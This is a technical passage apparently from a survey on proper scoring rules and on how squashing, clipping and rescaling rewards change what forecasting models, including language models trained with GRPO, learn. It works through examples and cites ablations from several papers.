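The log score's penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probabilities to the reported ones. For the spherical score, if the true probabilities $(p,1-p)$ and the reported ones $(q,1-q)$ are drawn as arrows, the average reward is the length of the true arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two, so the best report points in the same direction as the truth. In the beta family, the designer picks $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the weight function $w(t)$ is proportional to $t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}$. Beta(1,1) is the Brier score up to a constant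 factor. Turtel and colleagues tried Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8).

All these scores are best on average when the model reports the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. In the table below, one model reports 0.001 for an event with a probability of 0.01, and another reports 0.6 for an event with a probability of 0.5. The overall scale of a score is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

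| Score | Reporting 0.001 when the truth is 0.01 | Reporting 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 | Second penalty divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0141 | 0.0204 | 1.5 |
| Brier | 0.000081 | 0.0100 | 123 |
| Spherical | 0.000041 | 0.0137 | 335 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.000011 | 0.00061 | 55 |
| Beta(8,8) | below $10^{-15}$ | 0.0137 | over $10^{13}$ |

Under the log score, giving a one-in-a-hundred event a probability of one in a thousand is nearly as serious an error as giving a coin flip 60%. Under the Brier score it is less than 1% as serious, and under Beta(8,8) the penalty is practically zero. If the model that gave the coin flip 60% reported 58% instead, its log penalty would fall to 0.0130. It would then score better than the model that made the one-in-a-thousand error under the log score, but still much worse under the Brier score.

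The direction of an error also matters under the log score. If the true probability is 0.01, reports of 0.001 and 0.019 are equally far from it and have the same Brier penalty, but their log penalties are 0.0141 and 0.0026. Swapping the truth and the report also changes the log penalty, but not the Brier penalty. Reporting 0.01 when the truth is 0.001 has a log penalty of 0.0067, about half the penalty for reporting 0.001 when the truth is 0.01. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Savage showed in 1971 that any symmetric penalty from a proper score for two outcomes must be proportional to the Brier penalty, $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the truth and $q$ is the report.

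### Why the scores disagree about rare events

The differences are easier to understand when the probability is used to make a decision. A fruit grower can pay to protect a crop on nights that might bring frost. In units where losing the crop costs 1, protecting it costs $t$, a number between 0 and 1. A grower who trusts the forecast will protect the crop whenever the forecast probability of frost, $p$, is at least $t$, so $t$ is the grower's threshold. Compared with someone who knows the outcome in advance, a grower who protects the crop on a frost-free night spends an extra $t$, and one who leaves it exposed to frost loses an extra $1-t$, because protection would have cost $t$ anyway. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) call this excess cost regret in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*.

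Suppose the true chance of frost is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.001. Growers with thresholds below 0.001 protect their crops under either probability, and growers with thresholds above 0.01 protect them under neither. The error changes the decision only for growers with thresholds in between. A grower with a threshold of 0.005, for example, leaves the crop exposed, with an average regret of 0.01 × 0.995 = 0.00995. Protecting it would have an average regret of 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495. The difference is 0.005, which is the distance between the threshold and the true probability.

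This holds for every threshold $t$ between the report and the truth: the wrong decision costs $|t-q|$ on average. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight $w(t)$ for each, gives the penalty

$$D(q,p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

The formula also works when $p$ is below $q$, because two minus signs cancel. With a constant weight of 2, the integral is $(p-q)^2$, the Brier penalty. With $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$, it is the KL divergence. A non-negative weight makes the penalty non-negative for every report, so the score is proper whenever the integrals exist. The score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere.

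Mark Schervish, building on work from the 1960s and 1970s, proved the converse in 1989, that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of this kind. Choosing such a score therefore amounts to choosing a weight for each threshold. The weight is the second derivative of the convex curve in Savage's construction, which was applied earlier to squared error. The second derivative of $t^2$ is 2, and that of $t\log t+(1-t)\log(1-t)$ is $1/(t(1-t))$.

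*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this representation to estimate a forecaster's score without seeing the probabilities. For the Brier score, an evaluator can draw a threshold at random between 0 and 1, ask only whether the hidden probability reaches it, and record twice the regret of the resulting decision. If the hidden probability is 0.3 and the event happens, the average of these records is $2\int_{0.3}^1(1-t)\,dt=0.49$, which equals the Brier score.

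The weights explain the comparison of the two errors. Between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, the log weight is about 4, twice the Brier weight. Between 0.001 and 0.01, the log weight falls from 1,001 to 101, while the Brier weight is still 2. Flores and colleagues explain the same difference using log-odds, the logarithm of $t/(1-t)$. The log score weights thresholds evenly on the log-odds scale, and the Brier score weights them evenly on the probability scale. The interval from 0.001 to 0.01 covers 2.3 units of log-odds but only 0.009 units of probability, while the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 covers 0.4 units of log-odds and 0.1 units of probability.

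Beta(2,8) weights probabilities near 0.125 most heavily, consistent with Turtel and colleagues' description of it as putting more weight on low probabilities. But its weight falls to zero at 0, so the score is of little use for teaching a model to tell 0.001 from 0.01. Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight near 0.5. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow in a fixed ratio, the weight concentrates at the threshold $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the score comes to depend only on whether the reported probability is on the correct side of that threshold.

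Betting gives a reason to prefer the log score. Suppose a bettor repeatedly divides all her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the reported probabilities, at fixed payouts. Her average growth in log wealth falls short of the best possible rate by exactly the KL divergence. If she reports 0.001 for events with a probability of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.0141 per bet. After 100 bets, she would typically have about a quarter of the money she would have had using the true probability. Few users of forecasts stake everything on each question, but for those who compound their gains and losses, the log score measures how much growth they lose when the probabilities are wrong.

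Buja and colleagues see the same weight as a problem because it implies a heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates, which has caused trouble in logistic regression. A simple model that cannot fit both ends of the scale at once may fit both badly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) adds that the log weight grows without limit towards 0 and 1 and has an infinite total. Buja and colleagues expect the choice of weight to matter less for flexible models. A language model is flexible, but it may still be far from the optimum after a few hundred training steps, so their expectation may not apply.

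Errors in recorded outcomes are another reason for caution. Suppose a resolver gets 1% of outcomes wrong in either direction. An event with a true probability of 0.001 will then appear to happen 1.1% of the time, so reporting 0.011 will minimize the expected penalty under any strictly proper score. Under the log score, reporting the true probability of 0.001 instead adds 0.016 to the expected penalty, about 80% of what reporting 0.6 on a fair coin adds. Under the Brier score, the corresponding figure is 1%. The log score therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to learn the resolver's mistakes.

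*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) observes that there is no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to all others. That is true in the abstract, but a designer who knows the probability thresholds at which people will act has a reason to choose a score that puts more weight on those thresholds.

### Outcomes that have an order

With more than two outcomes, the scores also differ in how they handle the probability on outcomes that did not occur. The Brier score becomes the sum of squared differences over all outcomes,

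$$\sum_j (p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y])^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. For two outcomes this is twice the earlier version. Suppose a model gives 50% to the outcome that occurred. If the other half all sits on one wrong outcome, the sum is 0.5. If it is split evenly between two wrong outcomes, the sum is 0.375. The log reward is $\log 0.5$ in both cases, since it depends only on the probability of what happened.

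Neither score uses the order of the outcomes. If inflation turns out to be 4%, a model that put all its probability on 3% gets the same score as one that put it all on 12%. Gneiting and Raftery recall a dispute about this. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability in a small interval containing the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Atmospheric scientists wanted scores that also give credit for probability on other values close to the true one.

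The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives that credit by turning one forecast of a number into many yes-or-no forecasts. For each value $z$, the question is whether the outcome will be at most $z$. The forecast distribution answers with a probability $F(z)$, and the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of all these answers:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\big)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

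Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. Park and colleagues trained a set of rollouts to match a distribution, and their group reward is the negative of the right-hand form with rollouts in place of the draws. If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the CRPS to James Matheson and Robert Winkler, who published it in 1976, and confirms that it is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery limit strictness to distributions with finite means.

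Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, apply both kinds of score to the same forecasts. Their language model predicts how much faster a candidate program will run on a graphics processor than a reference program. It spreads its probability over eight bins, ordered from much slower to much faster. Their Brier score is half the sum of squared differences across the bins. Their CRPS is the average squared difference between cumulative probabilities at the seven boundaries between bins. Suppose the measured speed falls in bin 4:

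| Forecast | Brier | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| All on bin 5 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| All on bin 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Half on bin 3, half on bin 5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Half on bin 4, half on bin 8 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the CRPS. The Brier score is the same for a miss by one bin and a miss by four, while the CRPS is four times as high for the larger miss. The two scores rank the last two forecasts in opposite order. The forecast split between bins 3 and 5 gives no probability to the true bin, yet it has the best CRPS in the table because all its probability is close to the true bin. The log score would be infinitely bad for every forecast except the last.

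CRPS gives credit for near misses, but the model still does best by reporting the true distribution. The average CRPS penalty is the squared gap between the reported and true cumulative probabilities, summed over the bin boundaries, and it is zero only for the true distribution. A simpler reward, the total probability within one bin of the outcome, would lose this property, because the model would do best by putting all its probability on the bin that, together with its neighbours, is most likely to contain the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a score of this kind, published in 1999, is improper.

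The CRPS depends on the scale of measurement. Khan and colleagues divide speeds into bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, each covering a factor of about 1.4, so an error of one bin is roughly the same percentage error at any speed. A CRPS computed on raw speeds would give more weight to the fastest programs.

The CRPS also partly makes up for the flat Brier weighting of rare events, because it gives a rare outcome more weight the farther it is from the others. In the spare-part example, demand is 100 units with probability 0.1. A model that reports 0.01 and moves the remaining 0.09 to 10 units receives a penalty of 90 × 0.09² = 0.73, because its cumulative probabilities are wrong over a stretch of 90 units. If the large orders were for 1,000 units, the penalty for the same mistake would be 8.0.

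For continuous quantities, the log score uses the height of the forecast's density curve at the outcome, and a forecaster can exploit this if the quantity is not really continuous. In a 2005 forecasting contest in Southampton, some outcomes took only particular values, and Gneiting and Raftery explain that the log score encouraged entrants to put artificially tall spikes at those values. Forecasters can't exploit the CRPS this way because it uses cumulative probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

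### How a floor on the log score changes the target

If a model reports 0 and the event happens, the log reward is minus infinity, which would ruin a training run. Trainers therefore limit the penalty, and whether the score stays proper depends on how they limit it.

Ye and colleagues analyse a version that replaces the probability of the realised outcome with 0.001 whenever it is lower. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0005. An honest forecaster earns $\log 0.9995$ if the event does not happen and, because of the floor, $\log 0.001$ if it does. A forecaster who reports 0 earns $\log 1 = 0$ in the first case and the same $\log 0.001$ in the second. Reporting 0 is never worse and usually better. For a true probability $\delta$ below the floor, the average gain is

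$$-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta) > 0,$$

or about 0.0005 in this example. The floored score is therefore not proper.

The floor also distorts the incentive for probabilities somewhat above it. For an event with a probability of 0.002, the honest report earns −0.0144 on average and a report of 0 earns −0.0138. The honest report scores better only when the true probability exceeds about 0.0027, roughly the floor times $e$. The gains from reporting 0 are so small that a forecaster might never learn to do it in a noisy training run. But a report of 0 rules an event out, and a user who takes it literally would bet against the event at any odds. Ye and colleagues avoid the problem in their main experiments by training on the Brier score, which needs no floor.

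Turtel and colleagues use a similar but less harmful limit. They clip the reported probability itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring. A report of 0 then counts as 0.001 whether or not the event happens, and the reward when it does not happen is $\log 0.999$ instead of 0. All reports from 0 to 0.001 earn the same reward, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. The score is still proper but not strictly proper, because when the true probability lies outside the clipping range, some other reports earn the same expected reward as reporting it.

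Clipping sets the weight to zero for thresholds below 0.001 and above 0.999. Flores and colleagues deliberately use much narrower ranges to build versions of the Brier and log scores that cover only the thresholds relevant to a decision. The one-sided floor can't be interpreted as a weighting of thresholds, because below 0.001 it removes the incentive to raise the report but leaves the incentive to lower it.

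### What a reward for correct answers teaches

The simplest reward for a yes-or-no question is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability $p$ when a trainer samples it. Its average reward is

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p),$$

which is linear in $p$, so the policy narrows to the more likely answer. For an event with a probability of 51%, the model learns to answer "yes" every time. If three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, it learns to give the first every time and is wrong on 60% of questions.

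A forecaster gets the same average reward if it is rewarded with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and warn that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

Khan and colleagues use a different correctness reward, which gives 1 if the bin with the highest stated probability is the right one. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true distribution maximizes the expected reward, but so does reporting any other distribution with the same highest bin. A model could report 100% or 30% for that bin and receive the same reward, so they also train with a Brier or CRPS term added.

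One small change makes the reward for sampled answers much more informative. Let $p_a$ be the probability with which the model gives answer $a$, and let the reward be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, minus $p_a$. A confident answer then earns little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong. The REINFORCE update treats the reward as a fixed number and averages over the sampled answers:

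$$\sum_a p_a\big(\mathbf{1}[a=y]-p_a\big)\nabla\log p_a=\sum_a\big(\mathbf{1}[a=y]-p_a\big)\nabla p_a=\nabla\Big(p_y-\tfrac12\sum_a p_a^2\Big).$$

The first step uses $p_a\nabla\log p_a=\nabla p_a$. Apart from a constant, the expression in the last brackets is half the negative Brier score over all outcomes, $2p_y-\sum_a p_a^2-1$. On average, the update therefore follows half the gradient of that score, which for a yes-or-no event equals the full gradient of $-(p-y)^2$. On a question with a 70% chance of "yes", the model now learns to answer "yes" 70% of the time instead of every time.

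The average reward is a poor measure of progress in such a run. It is zero for the honest policy, which answers "yes" 70% of the time, and reaches its maximum of 0.02 for a policy that answers "yes" 60% of the time. An optimiser that maximised the average reward would therefore stop at 60%. Training ends at 70% because the update treats $p_a$ in the reward as a constant, even though it changes with the policy.

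If the trainer can read off the probability of every answer, sampling is unnecessary. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a small model to sort legal documents by applying proper scores directly to the probability it outputs for each option. They state that this reaches the same optimum as a policy gradient on a calibration reward, without the variance.

The identity holds only if the subtracted number is the model's probability of giving the answer. A language model that writes "yes, 70%" chooses the number separately from the answer. Subtracting the written number would reward the model for writing a smaller number, whatever the outcome, and it would learn to write 0%.

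## What squashing and rescaling the error do

Several teams that train forecasters on time series transform the error before using it as a reward. Some use a formula that keeps the reward between fixed limits, and some also divide the error by a scale so that a series with values in the thousands does not outweigh one with values in the hundredths. On any single question, the most accurate rollout still gets the highest reward. But training favors the forecast with the highest average reward over all the outcomes that could have happened, and a formula can change which forecast that is even if it preserves the ranking for each outcome.

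### Four published formulas

Cazaux and colleagues, who fine-tune a model of stock returns, use the reward $2e^{-m}-1$, where $m$ is the mean squared error of a forecast over the period it covers. The reward is 1 for a perfect forecast and approaches −1 as the error grows.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, train a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes out its reasoning and then, on most datasets, the next 96 values of the series. They turn the error into a reward with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

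$$2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-2m}}\right)=1-\tanh m.$$

This reward falls from 1 to 0.

*TimeRFT* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes foundation models for time series, which are networks pretrained on large collections of series. It scores each forecast in patches, or short runs of consecutive values. The accuracy reward for a patch is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is computed from the errors after they are divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the forecast window. The method adds small terms for the shape of the forecast, then compresses any total reward $r$ of at least 0.8 to $0.8+0.01\ln(r-0.8+1)$.

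*REATS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to combine forecasts from existing models, four by default, instead of predicting the series itself. The language model reads a description of the series and assigns each forecasting model a percentage, which is its weight in the averaged forecast. Once the outcome is known, the trainer calculates the oracle weights, which would have given the lowest squared error. The main reward is $1/(1+20\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the squared error of the chosen weights minus that of the oracle weights.

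| Reward | Error 0.01 | Error 0.1 | Error 1 | Error 4 | Error 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2e^{-m}-1$ | 0.980 | 0.810 | −0.264 | −0.963 | −0.9998 |
| $1-\tanh m$ | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.238 | 0.0007 | below 0.0000001 |
| $e^{-m}$, before compression | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| $1/(1+20\delta)$ | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The teams measure error in different units, so the columns show the shapes of the curves but can't be used to compare the systems. In the first row, the exponential changes the target, but the factor of 2 and the −1 do not.

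### A bounded reward has a different target

Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The mean is 1.6, and it has the lowest average squared error, 3.84, compared with 6.4 for a report of 0. Now let the reward be $e^{-(x-y)^2}$, where $x$ is the report and $y$ the outcome. A report of 1.6 misses by 1.6 or by 2.4, and earns

$$0.6\,e^{-2.56}+0.4\,e^{-5.76}\approx 0.05.$$

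A report of 0 earns 1 when the outcome is 0 and almost nothing when it is 4, so its average reward is 0.60. The best report is therefore 0, the more likely of the two outcomes. In this example, the sigmoid and the reciprocal give the same result when applied to the squared error.

If the trainer could average the squared error over both outcomes first and then take the exponential, 1.6 would still get the highest reward. But each question has only one outcome, so the exponential comes before the averaging.

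A report of 4 gets an average reward of 0.40, which is worse than a report of 0 gets but much better than any report in the middle. A policy whose forecasts all start near 4 may therefore stay there, since small moves towards 0 lower the reward. Average squared error doesn't cause this problem, because it falls steadily as forecasts move towards the mean from any starting point.

Far from the outcome, the reward is almost flat. If four rollouts miss by 3, 4, 5 and 6 units, their squared errors range from 9 to 36, but under the reward $2e^{-m}-1$, where $m$ is the squared error, all four rewards lie within 0.00025 of each other. With mean-centred advantages, the model learns next to nothing from this group. By contrast, the rewards for two rollouts that miss by 0.5 and 1 unit differ by 0.82.

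Widening the reward curve by increasing $s$ moves the forecast with the highest expected reward back toward the mean. The table shows this for the same two outcomes with the reward $e^{-(x-y)^2/s^2}$. The last column is the difference in reward between missing by 1 and missing by 2.

| Scale $s$ | Best report | Gain from missing by 1 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
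| 3 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.03 |

When the errors are small compared with $s$, the reward is close to $1-(x-y)^2/s^2$, which is linear in the squared error, so the forecast that maximizes expected reward is close to the mean. However, good and mediocre forecasts then earn nearly the same reward.

Setting the slope of the average reward to zero shows what happens between these extremes. The best report $x$ satisfies

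$$x=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,e^{-(x-Y)^2/s^2}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-(x-Y)^2/s^2}\big]},$$

which is a weighted mean in which outcomes far from the report count for little. Statisticians know one minus this reward as the Welsch loss, and one minus the reciprocal of squared error as the Geman-McClure loss. Both go further than Huber loss. Under Huber loss, a distant outcome still has a limited influence on the best report, while under these two its influence fades to nothing. In the spare-part example, real orders for 100 units would have practically no effect on the forecast unless the scale were tens of units wide.

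If the outcomes are symmetric around a single peak, the mean is also the centre of the most likely region, so the bounded reward still trains the forecaster to predict the mean. Stock returns are roughly like this, so Cazaux and colleagues' choice may do little harm. Their models also have test errors between about 0.12 and 0.20, and at an error of 0.2 the slope of the exponential is still 82% of its slope at zero. Only periods with unusually large price moves fall in the flat region. The bounded reward would do much more harm in forecasts for a product with occasional bulk orders or a river that sometimes floods.

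### The case for bounding the reward

The main argument for a bounded reward is that it keeps very bad rollouts from dominating the update. Zhang and colleagues consider a group of five rollouts whose errors exceed the oracle's by $\delta$ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. If the reward is $-\delta$, the rewards of the best two differ by 0.009 and those of the worst two by 1.5, so the update mostly moves the model away from the worst rollout. Under the reciprocal reward, the differences are 0.147 and 0.067. Once the rewards are divided by their spread within the group, the gap between the best two is 32 times as large as under $-\delta$. This larger gap helps the model distinguish good weights from slightly better ones late in training, when most rollouts are good.

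But large errors can also come from a surprising outcome, and the reciprocal shrinks the differences between those errors too. Suppose one candidate model always forecasts 0 and another always forecasts 4, with the same two outcomes as before. The oracle puts all the weight on whichever model is right, so $\delta$ equals the squared error. Giving the first model 60% of the weight produces a forecast of 1.6 and the lowest average error. Under the reciprocal reward, the language model gets the highest average reward by giving the first model nearly 100%, which loses the benefit of combining them. The distortion may be modest on real data, because the trained system's mean squared error averaged 0.108 over eight benchmarks with one set of candidates, and the gaps to the oracle are smaller than that.

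Subtracting the oracle's error helps the reciprocal reward distinguish between rollouts on noisy data. Suppose the oracle weights have an error of 1 on a noisy stretch of data, and two rollouts have errors of 1.01 and 1.10. Without the subtraction, their rewards would be 0.047 and 0.043. With it, they are 0.833 and 0.333. The rewards of Zhou and Cazaux and their colleagues have no such correction, so when a period turns out to be noisy, every rollout's error lies on the flat part of the curve and the period contributes little to training. Subtraction alone would make no difference with a reward of $-\delta$, because all rollouts in a group share the same oracle error and the group mean removes it.

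Zhang and colleagues also base a fifth of the reward on how close the model's weights are to the oracle's, which can lead the model towards the wrong weights. Suppose two candidate models forecast 0 and 4, and the outcome is −4 or 4 with equal probability. The oracle puts all the weight on the first candidate when the outcome is −4 and all of it on the second when the outcome is 4, so its weights average 50% each. Using those average weights gives a forecast of 2, with an average squared error of 20, compared with 16 for the first candidate alone. Their ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component at a time, supports this concern only in part. The closeness term helped on the small exchange-rate dataset, but leaving it out gave the best results on the larger electricity and weather datasets.

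Their experiments come nearest to isolating the transformation. They trained with ordinary GRPO under both rewards and compared mean squared error on three datasets:

| Dataset | Reciprocal reward | Reward $-\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.1587 | 0.1753 |
| Electricity | 0.1463 | 0.1503 |
| Weather | 0.0061 | 0.0167 |

The error is about 9% lower on exchange rates and 3% lower on electricity. The large drop on weather is weak evidence, because the same system has an error of 0.0206 on that dataset in the paper's main results, which is worse than the 0.0167 for $-\delta$. The settings of the two experiments presumably differed.

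A further test compared the reciprocal with an exponential, $e^{-10\delta}$, and a straight line cut off at zero, $\max(0,1-2\delta)$. The reciprocal gave the lowest error on both datasets. The three curves differ in scale as well as shape. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 0.01, the reciprocal falls by 0.17, the exponential by 0.10 and the line by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants using three criteria for how fast a reward should fall, and no constant lets the straight line meet all three. The test therefore supports their reciprocal over these two alternatives, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the reciprocal's shape.

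Li and colleagues add the true outcome to each group of rollouts as an extra member with the highest possible reward, about 1.02. Compression at the top of the scale instead helps keep this member from raising the group mean above every rollout's reward. Suppose three rollouts of a single patch earn 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The extra member raises the group mean to 0.605, so training discourages all three because they fall below it. Compression lowers the extra member's reward to 0.802 and the mean to 0.55, so training reinforces the best rollout.

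The drawback is that the reward also becomes nearly flat around the outcome. Above 0.8, the compressed reward rises at most a hundredth as fast as the original. If the shape terms are perfect, a patch reaches 0.8 once its typical error falls to about half the standard deviation of the outcome window. Inside that range, the reward resembles the tolerance rewards whose target is the centre of the most probable window. Removing the compression raised test squared error by about 5% on road-traffic and power-transformer data and about 15% on electricity-demand data. This is evidence that compression helps when the true outcome is in the group, but it doesn't show that compression would help when the outcome is absent.

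There is less evidence for the exponential and the sigmoid. Cazaux and colleagues report better results when they kept the reward between −1 and 1, but they give no figures for the comparison. The gains from their fine-tuning are also small. On financial stocks, the best GRPO runs lowered the squared error from 0.202 to 0.195. Li and colleagues keep the exponential in all their main ablations, so these don't isolate its effect.

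Zhou and colleagues also have no run without the sigmoid. They tried four error measures in the accuracy reward on three datasets: squared error, absolute error, percentage error and dynamic time warping, which compares shapes after stretching them in time. Squared error did best, followed by absolute error. They attribute this to squared error penalising large deviations more strongly. But the sigmoid removes most of that penalty, so the reward falls by only 0.005 as the squared error rises from 3 to 30.

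### Scaling before and after the outcome

Suppose a trainer divides each squared error by the variance of the series over the past month. That variance is known before the forecast, so it doesn't depend on the outcome, and the best report is still the mean. The division only changes how much weight each question gets relative to the others. This often helps, because otherwise a few series with large values would dominate the training.

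A scale calculated from the outcome has a different effect, because it varies between the outcomes of a single question. Suppose 1 and 9 are equally likely, and the trainer divides the error by 1 in the first case and by 3 in the second before squaring it. Errors on the outcome of 9 now count a ninth as much. The best report falls from 5 to

$$\frac{1\times 1+9\times\frac19}{1+\frac19}=1.8.$$

In general, if $s(Y)$ is the scale for outcome $Y$, the target is

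$$x^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y/s(Y)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[1/s(Y)^2\big]},$$

a weighted mean that favours outcomes with small scales. Percentage error lowers forecasts for a similar reason, since it divides by the outcome itself.

Li and colleagues use a scale of this second kind. They subtract the mean of the outcome window from both forecast and outcome, then divide both by the window's standard deviation. The mean cancels when the two are compared, which leaves the error divided by the standard deviation. Their aim of reducing the influence of differences in magnitude between series is reasonable, but the scaling also makes calm futures count for more than volatile ones.

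Suppose electricity demand tomorrow is equally likely to stay calm, fluctuating around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, or to surge, fluctuating around 20 with a standard deviation of 5. The model has to choose one level for the entire day. Mean demand is 15. After the division, errors on the calm day count 25 times as heavily, and the best level is 10.4. If the trainer then applies the exponential to the day's average error, the best level is almost exactly 10. A grid operator who relied on this forecast would be badly short of power whenever demand surged, which is half the time.

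The example is extreme, but many quantities do fluctuate more when they are high. Li and colleagues judge their trained models by squared and absolute error in the original units, so the best forecast under the training reward differs from the best forecast under the test. Their method's squared error was still about 10% lower on average than that of two supervised alternatives, so any bias from the scaling did not cancel the gains from the rest of the method. Their main ablations do not compare this scaling with a scale taken from past data, which would serve the same purpose without the bias. It would also avoid dividing by zero when the outcome window is completely flat.

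Zhou and colleagues also normalise forecasts and outcomes before computing the mean squared error in their reward. They do not specify whether the scale comes from the past or from the outcome, so a team reusing the reward would have to settle this first.

Once a trainer squashes the error, even a scale known in advance affects the target, because the scale sets the width of the curve. With outcomes of 0 and 4, dividing the error by 1 before the exponential gives a best report of 0, and dividing it by 5 gives 1.43. A trainer who both rescales and squashes the error therefore needs a scale that makes the series comparable and is also wide compared with the spread of plausible outcomes.

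### Rewards for trend, seasonality and turning points

Forecasts trained on squared error often look too smooth. Zhou and colleagues describe models that output a flat line at the average or copy the recent past, and note that their errors can be close to those of a forecast that follows the real pattern. Squared error rewards some of this smoothness. Suppose demand is 0 all day except for a peak of 10 units, which comes at 8:00 or at 10:00 with equal probability. The mean forecast has two peaks of 5, although no day has two peaks. Its squared errors always total 50. The squared errors of a forecast with one peak of 10 at 8:00 total 0 half the time and 200 otherwise, for an average of 100.

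An exponential reward on the day's mean squared error reverses this ranking. Over 24 hourly values, the two-peaked forecast gets a reward of 0.12, while the single-peak forecast gets 0.50 on average. Squashing can therefore make forecasts look more realistic because it moves them away from the mean. This may suit a user who wants a plausible example of a day, but not one who needs the expected demand at each hour.

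Many teams add separate rewards for the shape of the forecast. Zhou and colleagues split both the forecast and the outcome into a slow trend and a repeating seasonal pattern, then use a sigmoid-like curve to turn the squared error of each part into a bounded reward. This rewards the model for getting the trend right even when the short-term fluctuations are wrong. If the split uses moving averages or another linear method, the squared errors of the parts are still lowest on average when the model forecasts the mean. Such terms change which errors matter most while the model is imperfect, but they don't remove smoothness that comes from real uncertainty about timing.

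The turning-point reward does change the target. It gives up to 0.2 for the share of true local maxima that the forecast matches within a tolerance window, and up to 0.2 for the share of minima. It does not penalise predicted turning points that never happened. If matching depends only on timing, a forecast that zigzags at every step will match all the true ones. In normalised units, a zigzag of 0.1 in either direction adds about 0.01 to the squared error, so it lowers the accuracy reward by at most about 0.01 and can add up to 0.4 in turning-point reward. Zhou and colleagues do not report this behaviour. Dividing by the number of predicted turning points as well would remove the incentive.

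They removed each reward in turn and measured how much the squared error rose on two power-transformer datasets and one dataset of wind measurements. The length reward gives up to 0.1 for writing the full number of values.

| Reward removed | Transformers, hourly | Transformers, every 15 minutes | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 72% | 72% | 103% |
| Turning points | 34% | 52% | 71% |
| Trend | 27% | 18% | 31% |
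| Seasonality | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Length | under 1% | 12% | under 1% |

A turning-point reward cannot lower the best achievable squared error, so its large effect suggests the models were still far from the optimum and the extra signal helped them learn. The wind figure is less certain because it may reflect a copying error. The squared error is 2316.0214 without the turning-point reward and 2816.0214 in a different ablation, which removes timestamps from the prompt. These differ in a single digit, as do the absolute errors of the two runs, 22.3412 and 26.3412.

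Li and colleagues add a variability reward and a frequency reward. The variability reward encourages realistic ups and downs. To compute it, they convert the values in each patch into proportions with a softmax, which exponentiates the values and divides by their total, and compare the forecast's proportions with the outcome's. Adding a constant to every value leaves the proportions unchanged, so a patch that is exactly 5 units too high throughout still gets the maximum variability reward. Another term multiplies the variability reward by the accuracy reward, so this term is high only if the forecast's shape and level are both good.

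The frequency reward compares the waves of different lengths that make up the forecast and the outcome. If all frequencies had equal weight, the squared differences would add up to the ordinary squared error times a constant (Parseval's theorem). The reward therefore differs from squared error in its weighting, which rises exponentially with frequency. If the formula numbers the frequencies 1, 2, 3 and so on, the highest gets about 63% of the weight and the top three get 95%. This weighting counters smoothing, but in many series the fastest fluctuations are mostly noise, which no model can predict.

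Removing the variability reward raised squared error by 3% to 10% on the traffic, transformer and electricity-demand data, and removing the frequency reward raised it by 2% to 6%. The second result is surprising because the frequency reward enters only through a product term with a weight of 0.01, so it can change a total reward of about 1 by at most 0.01. The results table gives no spread across repeated runs, so some of these differences may be chance. Removing the selection of training examples by difficulty, which is not part of the reward formula, raised the error by 6% to 24%, more than removing any reward term.

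## How the optimiser's normalisation changes what is learned

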